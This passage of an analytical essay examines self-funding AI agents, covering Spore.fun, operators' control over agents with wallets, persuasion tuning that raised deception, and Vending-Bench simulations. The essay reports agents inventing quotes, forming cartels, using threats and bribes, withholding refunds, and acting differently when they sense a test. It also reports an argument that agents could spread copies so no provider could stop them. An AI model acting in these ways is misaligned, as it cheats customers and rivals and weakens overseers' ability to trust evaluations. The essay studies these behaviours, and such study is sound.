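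Selection also needs the profitable trait to pass from one agent to its copies. Software can do this exactly, because a copy can have the same model, instructions and tools. But copying a lucky agent does not copy its luck. If fifty identical agents each have a 40% chance of having a job accepted, then after ten jobs each, about three of them will have had seven or more accepted by chance. An operator who copied those three would get agents no better than the other forty-seven. Many agents also run on the same few models, which leaves less variation to select from. A developer who updates a model can also change all of its users' agents at once.

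Spore.fun, which members of the Phala Network team launched in December 2024, put these ideas into practice. Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months and interviewed two of its developers for *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent issued a memecoin, promoted it on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin reached a market value of $500,000, the agent could reproduce. Its offspring inherited its settings with random changes, for example to how often they posted. An agent that did not reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

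The agents reproduced as designed. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Hu and Rong concluded that the project had not produced the continuing evolution its makers hoped for.

Selection in Spore.fun had little to do with useful work, because whether an agent reproduced depended on the price of its coin. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money poured into Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as they existed, before either agent could have shown any merit. Traders known as snipers also watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up the initial supply of coins before ordinary buyers could. The project responded by spreading its money over seven possible launches, and later by keeping a coin's address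 secret until the early buying looked natural. Hu and Rong describe the first defence as a hastily written patch, so it presumably came from the developers and not from mutation. With so few agents and so much noise, the project shows that selection by money can be set up, but not which traits it would favour in a larger population.

Markets do not reliably select for skill, even over long periods. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley proved that traders with accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth if traders are equally patient and can bet on or insure against every possible outcome. This can fail if some of those bets are unavailable, because a mistaken belief may lead a trader to save more.

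Differences in patience can also overturn it. Suppose two agents repeatedly bet against each other on a fair coin, and each divides its money between heads and tails according to its beliefs. One knows the coin is fair, while its rival thinks heads has a 55% chance. This mistake costs the rival about 0.5% per toss on average, relative to the better-informed agent. But if the better-informed agent's operator withdraws 5% of its money after every toss and the rival's operator withdraws only 4%, the rival gains about 1% per toss in relative terms. In the long run, the worse forecaster therefore holds nearly all the money. Which agents come to dominate a market may depend on how much their operators withdraw, as well as on how well the agents trade.

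### Whether a wallet puts an agent beyond its operator's control

Domestication requires that people can stop an agent they do not like. Promoters of crypto agents sometimes say that a wallet frees an agent from such control. Xu argues that agents with their own blockchain accounts no longer need people to open bank accounts, sign contracts or process payments, and calls this the basis for "genuine agent autonomy".

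Allen and colleagues list this idea among the common misconceptions about crypto and AI. They separate intelligence autonomy, the ability to decide well, from execution autonomy, the ability to keep running when someone wants to stop the system. A wallet provides neither, since it does not make a model more intelligent or prevent an administrator from switching off the server. It provides automation by letting the agent pay without asking a person each time, which ordinary payment systems can also do. They acknowledge that blockchain payments are harder to block.

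Qu and colleagues agree about agents that only fund themselves, because a level 2 agent stops when its host shuts it down, however much money it has. They disagree about what the money could buy, because an agent with a surplus could spread copies across several providers and countries, so that no single company or government could stop them all. They argue that centralised control would make such agents rarer but could not prevent them.

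The two positions are compatible if Allen and colleagues are describing agents as they run today and Qu and colleagues are describing a later stage. But the later stage requires agents to earn a steady surplus, and the evidence on paid work makes that the weakest step. It also requires a language model that no supplier can withdraw.

Secure hardware does not make an agent fully independent. Hu and Rong write that running an agent in a trusted execution environment ensures "genuine autonomy", because nobody can read its keys or interfere with its program. But Allen and colleagues point out that whoever operates the machine can still interrupt the program and restart it from an earlier state, which erases everything it has learned since. Spore.fun's agents also still depended on their makers, because they ran on the Phala network, whose own team had built the project.

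A developer who wants to make money has another reason to keep some control. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the income of an agent's copies. Each copy could keep everything it earns, all of them could share one wallet with the developer, or each could have its own wallet and give the developer part of its surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer could still stop the copies by withdrawing the money. But they also note that an agent spread over many platforms is less exposed to a ban by any one of them, which protects the developer's income.

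Some people would release an independent agent as an experiment, without expecting a profit. Qu and colleagues argue that even a few such agents could matter, and compare them to early malware and to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by an attacker. The comparison supports their claim that rare programs can do lasting damage, but it is less informative about self-funding, because a botnet runs on other people's machines and doesn't have to pay for computing.

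## Tuning a model on what sells

Tuning, unlike selection, changes the model itself. A developer who tunes a model on successful sales pitches cannot tell from the sales figures whether a pitch succeeded because of a clear explanation or a false claim.

### Why a reward for sales can lower accuracy

Economists have studied the same problem in the pay of human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. Factory workers paid by the piece may similarly neglect quality if their employer can't easily judge it.

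In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays for whatever it can measure. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise expected pay minus the cost of effort and of bearing risk. Pay is risky because measured results depend partly on luck. The main result holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, so the example below leaves risk out. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without extra pay.

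Suppose a sales agent, human or artificial, puts effort *p* into persuasion and effort *a* into accuracy. Sales reveal *p* but not *a*, so the operator can pay a commission, *s*, only on persuasion. The agent's payoff is:

payoff = *sp* + 6(*p* + *a*) − ½*p*² − ½*a*² − ½*pa*

The term 6(*p* + *a*) is the agent's own willingness to do both tasks. The squared terms make each task harder the more of it the agent does, and the last term makes each task harder when the agent is busy with the other. The agent stops when a little more effort on either task would gain nothing, so *p* + ½*a* = 6 + *s* and *a* + ½*p* = 6, which gives *p* = 4 + 4*s*/3 and *a* = 4 − 2*s*/3. We also assume that the work is worth *p* × *a* to the operator before subtracting the agent's pay, because a persuasive pitch has little lasting value if customers cannot rely on it.

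| Commission | Persuasion | Accuracy | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small commission helps, but a large one destroys the value of the work even as the only figure the operator can see keeps rising. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract is a fixed wage with no commission when the unmeasured task is essential and effort can move freely between tasks.

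The comparison is loose, because a language model earns no wage and doesn't get tired. The score that a developer uses in training takes the place of the commission. In the example, accuracy falls only through neglect, but a false claim can itself win a sale, so the effect could be worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

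### Clicks and purchases as a training signal

Companies already tune models on commercial results. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisers' text. Meta used records of ads that differed only in their wording to build a reward model, a program that scores a text by how well it is likely to attract clicks. During reinforcement learning, AdLlama wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring text more likely. Meta deducted points for length and for straying too far from the original model, but not for false statements.

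In a ten-week trial in 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers, people clicked on about 3.3% of the ads they saw from advertisers with AdLlama, compared with 3.1% for advertisers with a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. Jiang and colleagues did not report whether the ads' accuracy changed. Advertisers had to select each text before Facebook showed it, which would stop some errors, but an advertiser may profit from an error that flatters its product.

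In *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese search company Baidu rewarded an ad-writing model for predicted conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants, but also penalised factual errors and exaggerated or misleading claims. Baidu's conversion rate rose by 9.19% relative to its previous system. Tuning can therefore raise conversions even with such penalties, although the conversion rate doesn't show how many misleading ads remained. *LLM-Auction* (2025), which proposes a way to place ads in language models' answers, still lists misleading claims and the excessive pursuit of short-term clicks among its open problems.

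### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether tuning a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated settings. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon electronics listings, campaign statements from biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts told them to stay faithful to the source text. Each setting had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

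For each training text, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played 20 audience members, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. Their personas came from a set of character sketches that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then tuned the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to produce the more popular message. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

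A larger model, GPT-4o, checked for misconduct. For sales, it checked whether a pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice, a test based on US consumer law. For disinformation, it checked whether a message contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. In one example, the original model did not mention a watch case's material, but after tuning it advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description.

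El and Zou summarise the results as 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains and the harms are different kinds of percentage. The gains are percentage points above an even split when the audience chose between messages from the tuned and the original model. The harms are relative increases, from low starting rates:

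| Setting | Contests the tuned model won | Misconduct before | Misconduct after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Elections | 54.9% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |

For every thousand messages of each type, tuning added about 3 deceptive sales pitches, 13 campaign statements with invented figures and 31 social media posts with invented figures. A real company would not necessarily sell 6.3% more, because real customers can decline to buy, while the simulated customers had to choose one of the two options.

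Two of the three pairs of headline figures also combine results from different models or methods. The 6.3-point sales gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its deception rate by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deception came from text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9 points. In the elections, the vote gain came from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen, though Llama's disinformation rose slightly more, by 26.2%. The social media figures come from the same model and method.

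The sales result is the weakest of the three. GPT-4o assessed each set of pitches three times, and in two passes it flagged 2.54% both before and after text feedback, so the whole 14.0% rise comes from the other pass. The social media result was much steadier, with all three passes between 1.56% and 1.76% before tuning and between 4.69% and 4.89% after. But Llama's social media disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

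### Whether the pressure to persuade is to blame

Some of the added misconduct may come from tuning itself, rather than from training on winning pitches. Qwen's sales pitches barely became more persuasive, with gains of 0.1 and 0.5 points, yet its deception rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% or 1.27%, depending on the method. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that models became less truthful after tuning on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but that tuning on Reddit posts had about the same effect. El and Zou compared their tuned models with the untuned originals. Training another copy on the pitches that the audience rejected would have helped to separate the effect of training on winning pitches from the effect of tuning itself.

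The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Averaged over both models and both methods, deceptive marketing still rose by 18.0%, compared with 29.1% for the original audience. Election disinformation did not change on average, and the rise in social media disinformation shrank from 71.1% to 9.2%.

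Real people also found the tuned pitches more persuasive, preferring Llama's tuned version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. The choices came from 38 people judging 49 products, so they were not fully independent. The test did not measure whether training on real customers would produce as much deception. El and Zou note that real users might recognise invented facts and punish them. They also compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones and found agreement on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but a sample that small cannot rule out errors larger than the 0.3-point change in the sales result.

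Stronger evidence came in October 2026 from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, in which Wei, Desai and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made inventions easier to spot. Another model played a juror and gave the probability that it would convict. The reward was the rise in that probability over three rounds of argument. Against a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, training increased the smaller model's average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points. The number of invented claims per case grew from about one to more than six. The trained models also invented more when they played house sellers and nutritionists, roles they had not been trained for.

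In the same experiment, misconduct fell when Wei and colleagues added a penalty for it to the reward, so further training did not by itself make the models dishonest. They analysed 8,800 trials and found that false information, coercion and logical argument were all among the tactics most strongly associated with a large shift in the juror's belief. A reward based only on belief does not distinguish between these tactics.

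*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training a model on the outcomes a company wanted had no clear effect on how often it lied. The agents handled customer service for an employer that would prefer not to give customers what they were owed. Before each conversation, the researchers asked a neutral question to check whether the agent knew what the customer was entitled to, so that they did not count ignorance as lying. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of the test conversations before tuning, 52% after training on conversations that ended as the company wanted, and 40% after training on conversations that ended as the customer deserved.

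The company-friendly training may have been too weak to matter, because only 10% of the practice conversations ended in the company's favour, compared with 49% in the customer's. The reward also differed. The agent decided whether to issue a refund, so it could satisfy the company without convincing anyone, whereas Wei and colleagues' prosecutors had to change the juror's mind.

All of these experiments used far smaller models than the best ones now available, and models differ widely in how honest they are before tuning. With only a business incentive and no tuning, GPT-5.5 told no lies in the customer-service test that Llama failed about half the time. No one has tested whether a model that starts out honest would stay honest under commercial tuning.

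### Warnings, penalties and buyers who check

Instructions alone give weak protection. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to their sources. Wei and colleagues gave theirs definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics. This at first reduced the number of different forbidden tactics per case by 6% to 14%, but the models soon returned to them as training continued. Some listed the forbidden tactics in their reasoning and then used them. Training on honest examples beforehand helped more, but this effect also faded.

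Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misconduct in a case, so using one kind increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. This cut misconduct by 55% to 72%, depending on the model and its earlier training. It also limited the gain in persuasion. The smaller model's effect on the juror grew by 27%, compared with about 76% when only persuasion was rewarded. Coercion fell more than falsehood did. Because each kind of misconduct counted once per case, a second invented fact carried no extra penalty. The same model imposed the penalties and measured the final misconduct, so part of the improvement could have come from learning to avoid its detection.

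The multitask example shows the same trade-off. Suppose the operator finds a way to measure accuracy and pays 3 per unit for it, in addition to the commission of 6. Accuracy rises from 0 back to 4, its level without any commission, and persuasion drops from 12 to 10. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different workers. An operator could have one model, tuned on sales, write the pitches and another, never rewarded for sales, check them against the product description.

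Teaching a model to recognise falsehoods had little effect by comparison. Wei and colleagues had found that the prosecutors sometimes failed to recognise their own inventions as false, which suggests that some were mistakes rather than deliberate lies. Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting invented claims, but they still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

Companies that offer tuning as a service can refuse a job. When El and Zou tried to tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI, the system rejected their election data but accepted the sales and social media data.

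Buyers could also make lying less profitable. Checking facts is a more promising way to do this than doubt alone, which may backfire. By the end of Wei and colleagues' training, the smaller model used false information in 73% of cases against a neutral juror and in nearly all cases against a stubborn one. In the customer-service test, every simulated customer could look up the company's policy, but the trusting ones seldom did. Trusting customers caught 32% of the lies told by the models that lied most, while sceptical customers caught 72%. The agents lied about equally often to both, but they had not trained against customers who checked. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found false claims in the emails of simulated trading companies, which suggests that untuned agents may keep making such claims even when they can be checked.

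Training against such buyers might change this. In a hypothetical market, an honest pitch succeeds 40% of the time, and a false one succeeds 60% of the time if the buyer believes it and never if the buyer catches it. Lying then sells more only if buyers catch fewer than a third of the lies. If buyers caught 32%, as the trusting customers did, the false pitch would succeed 40.8% of the time and tuning would slightly favour it. If they caught 72%, as the sceptical customers did, it would succeed only 16.8% of the time and tuning would favour honesty, unless the model learned to tell lies that buyers could not check.

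## Agents told to maximise a bank balance

An operator can also skip the tuning and tell a finished model to make as much money as possible. Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, has given that instruction to more than sixty models in a simulation called Vending-Bench 2.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and pays $2 a day for the location. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders stock by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The simulation lasts a year unless the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

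Some of the agent's suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the terms after making an attractive offer, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent is told that it will be "judged solely on [its] bank account balance" at the end of the year, so a dollar saved with a false claim counts as much as one saved by finding a cheaper wholesaler.

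In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes the July 2026 contest, in which the agents wrote to each other under human names. They knew that their rivals were AI models but not which ones. They could also report problems to a management address, but they always got the same noncommittal reply and no intervention.

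### Cartels, false quotes and unpaid refunds

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026. Inc. gives its average final balance as about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some of its methods were dishonest. Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings, reports that the agent won a 40% price cut from one supplier by claiming to order 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it was also buying from competitors. It promised a customer a $3.50 refund and never paid it, and its review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes. In the Arena, it persuaded all three rivals to join a cartel, a group of competitors that agree on prices. Futurism reports that the price of a bottle of water rose to $3.

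Andon Labs saw similar conduct in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, two later Anthropic models, but much less of it in Opus 4.8. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model, though the model still fixed prices. In one Arena game it considered whether a rival might report it, decided the simulation's rules allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it refused to collude, it seemed to be avoiding a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused, reasoning that ethics mattered more than a short-term gain.

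The next model, Fable 5, returned to the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model invented a lower quote from a competing distributor, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

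Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs also used other business simulations of its own. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs in these simulations, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to make a deal. The number of emails cannot be the whole explanation, because Fable 5's emails were also more than twice as likely to propose coordination.

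Opus 5 followed in July and played six Arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It proposed or joined a cartel in every game. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, reports that Opus 5 first objected that the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids price-fixing. It then tried to fix prices anyway, and used threats and bribes when GPT-5.6 Sol refused. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while Kimi K3 kept its price up and lost out to both rivals.

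Сизов describes another broken price agreement, this one broken by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proposed it. All three agents paid $1.50 for a drink, and they agreed not to sell below $2.15. GPT-5.6 Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. If the three machines sold 90 bottles a day between them, each agent would sell 30 at $2.15 and earn $19.50. An agent that charged one cent less could sell all 90 and earn $57.60 a day until the others responded. Once they also charged $2.14, each would earn $19.20, so the price cut would then cost the agent that started it only 30 cents a day. When Opus 5 did match the price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and asked for its rival to be fined or disqualified.

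By late September, the newest models no longer formed cartels in their games, but they still lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs for each model and four Arena games between them. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The other two did not collude either, but all three models deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes ordinary mistakes, which are common because models often misremember prices.

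The evidence against Opus 5.5 is strong even by that test. On day 200 of one run, it reduced the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about a fifth and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those lower prices. It also described three weeks of business with that distributor as "months". On day 6 of another run, it asked its supplier for a discount and was turned down. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them.

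Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, also lied to rivals and refused most refunds. When a supplier sent the same shipment twice, Grok kept quiet and recorded this in its notes as a policy. GPT-6 Sol kept goods suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. It was the first OpenAI model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. The larger GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs tested earlier the same month, never lied.

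By day 6 an agent hasn't had months of trading to learn from, so a lie that early must come from its instructions and the tendencies the model already had. The instructions alone don't explain it, because GPT-6 Astra had the same goal and stayed honest. Earlier training seems to explain much of the difference. Novak reports that Anthropic dropped training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents" before releasing Opus 4.8, and that Andon Labs thinks this training contributed to the earlier models' dishonesty.

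### Whether the misconduct paid

A single lie could pay, as when Opus 4.6 got its 40% discount and Opus 5.5 got the prices it had invented. But if dishonesty were the main source of profit, the models that lied most should have the highest balances. The table shows average balances from solo runs, alongside the conduct Andon Labs observed in solo runs and in the Arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
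|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined cartels and ignored refund requests |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Joined cartels and lied about refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid refunds but broke two truces |
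| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but did not collude |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and customers, and organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and did not collude |

The two models with the cleanest records are at the top and bottom of the table. Fable 5, which proposed the most collusion in its Arena games, earned too little to make the top ten in September and came last in that contest. The table doesn't show that honesty raises earnings, though, because the models also differ in skill. GPT-6 Astra might have earned more if it had lied. To measure how lying affects earnings, someone would have to run one model many times with and without a strict ban on false claims, and compare the balances.

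Other differences between the models explain a good deal of the variation in their earnings. Andon Labs found that the highest earners used their tools steadily all year and got good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Opus 4.8 lied less than Opus 4.7 and also earned less, but it made mistakes that honesty doesn't require. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty.

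In solo runs, Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5. It also gave up collusion, but this cannot explain the difference, because solo runs have no rivals to collude with.

Refunds cost very little. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refunded customers $655 over the six Arena games in July and still won, while Opus 5 refunded $8.54. The difference is about $108 a game, or roughly 1% of what either model makes in a year when operating alone. In one run, Opus 5 had worked out that ignoring refund emails saved money and carried no clear penalty. There was indeed no penalty, but the saving was too small to affect who won. In a real business, the unpaid customers might also have stopped buying or disputed the charge.

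Collusion is a similarly weak way to win, because a higher price benefits every member of the cartel. A seller that refuses to join can charge slightly less and take most of the customers. This may be partly why GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April, even though it earned much less alone. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics. GPT-5.6 Sol's win over Opus 5 is less flattering, because it deceived its rivals, although it treated its customers well.

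An operator who looks only at profit might not notice the difference between an honest agent and a dishonest one. GPT-6 Astra, which was honest, finished $1,087 ahead of GPT-6 Sol, which lied, but a simulated year cost $810 in fees for Astra and $104 for Sol. After those fees, Astra's lead is about $380. Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either way on Astra's balance, so five or six runs cannot establish which model is more profitable. An operator who chose by profit would be choosing almost at random between the two, and one with little money to spend would choose Sol because its fees are lower.

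The leaderboard has changed since September. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with $16,484 and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The article does not describe how Gemini 4 Carbon treated suppliers or customers.

The evidence about conduct is weaker than the evidence about money. Most of it is examples that Andon Labs picked from runs thousands of messages long. These show that a model lied, but not how often. The Arena counts come from four to six games per contest, and one quarrel can produce several broken truces. Opponents also change from contest to contest, so a model that never colluded may have had no willing partner. The instructions may have varied too. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, which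 a model could reasonably read as permission to act ruthlessly.

### Models that know it is a simulation

If a model believes it is playing a business game, its false quotes may reveal little about how it would treat a real supplier, just as bluffing at poker does not make someone dishonest. The models' own reasoning gives this objection some support. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 justified a cartel by pointing out that "the sim" allowed it.

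Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has shown that models can tell a test from real work as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. TechFeed reports his reply in connection with an apparent contradiction between Andon Labs' results for Opus 5 and Anthropic's. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic had reported that the model deceived people less often than its other recent models. Both findings could be correct, because Anthropic's standard audits and a year of competition for money test different things.

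Petersson's answer is strongest for an agent that mistakes a real job for a simulation, because it would cheat real people while believing that it was harming nobody. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in the simulation even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had thought that nothing in the simulation mattered, it should have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect, rather than the misconduct that does the most harm.

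Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task designed to tempt models into an illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, since they come from one task and a few days' work, but they suggest that a simulation could understate misconduct as easily as exaggerate it.

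新智元 reports that during its year with the vending machine, Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details of the paper about it, such as each product's set sensitivity to price. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. These suspicions had some basis, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and ones that close without warning. The model placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale discounts, and paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution.

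Anthropic has tried to measure how common such awareness is by looking inside its models for signs that they were treating an audit as a test and that this had shaped a particular choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema argues that without this it is hard to know how far to trust the audits. The same gap affects Vending-Bench, where a model could behave better or worse than it would in a real shop, and the difference probably varies between models.

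### Shops with real customers

Project Vend removes some of the doubt because it was a real business. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic reports that employees talked Claude into handing out discount codes, and that it gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. Radio Royal adds that Claude was so prone to hallucination (stating invented things as fact) that it promised to meet customers in person. Staff at a newspaper toyed with a later machine in their own office in a similar way, and Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation, wine and a live fish.

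Andon Labs has since expanded such trials. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, which had sold over $14,000 of goods to more than 500 people. The company was monitoring the agents for deception, power-seeking and attempts to scam customers. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson says the company went further partly because of uncertainty about simulations. Andon Labs now has agents running a shop on Union Street in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Mona, the agent in Stockholm, had made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. Mona also accepted promotional offers, and lost money on an event it took on for the exposure.

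In these accounts the agents mostly lose money by being too generous or too trusting, whereas the most striking stories from the simulation are about agents cheating others. This comparison cannot show that models behave well when real people are involved, because the model and the setting also differed. Project Vend used a model from early 2025, long before the ones that organised cartels. Its customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing its limits, and people were watching it closely. The office shop also had no nearby competitor to fix prices with.

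Agents can be gullible in simulations as well as in real shops. Opus 4.8 lost thousands of simulated dollars to fraudulent suppliers after Anthropic dropped the training that had made earlier models harder to cheat. Those earlier models were also better at cheating others. A developer who wants an agent that real customers can't easily cheat could easily reverse Anthropic's change by rewarding the agent for coming out ahead in negotiations with dishonest opponents. If the reward does not distinguish between spotting a false quote and making one up, the agent may learn to do both. GPT-6 Astra outearned every model that Andon Labs had caught lying, which suggests that the two skills can be separated, at least in a simulation.

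## What agents do when they are losing money

Every model in the vending-machine table finished the simulated year thousands of dollars ahead on average. An agent running out of money may behave differently, because it has little left to lose. The danger is greatest for an agent that fails the break-even condition and has no operator willing to refill its wallet.

### A bad bet that is the only way to stay online

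Suppose an agent has $100 and needs $150 tomorrow to stay online. It has time for only one piece of work. It could take a safe job that adds $20, or stake all $100 on a bet that has a 30% chance of returning $200 and otherwise returns nothing. The bet returns $60 on average.

An operator who scores the agent on its money would want it to take the safe job, since $120 is twice $60. But the agent can't pay its bill with $120, so the safe job gives it no chance of survival. If the operator scores the agent only on whether it is still running tomorrow, the gamble is better because it offers a 30% chance.

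A survival score also makes an agent indifferent to how much it loses. Suppose it could stake just $50 at the same odds, which would leave it with either $150 or $50. Its chance of survival would still be 30%, and it would have $80 on average instead of $60. But the score gives it no reason to prefer the smaller bet, because money left after it goes offline doesn't add to the score.

The switch from caution to recklessness can be sudden. If the bill is $120 or less, the safe job guarantees survival and the gamble is the worse choice by either measure. If the bill is between $120 and $200, only the gamble can cover it. Above $200, no action can, so the agent gets the same score whatever it does. A developer who tests the agent only when it has plenty of money would see it take the safe job every time, and would not learn what it does when the safe job can't cover the bill.

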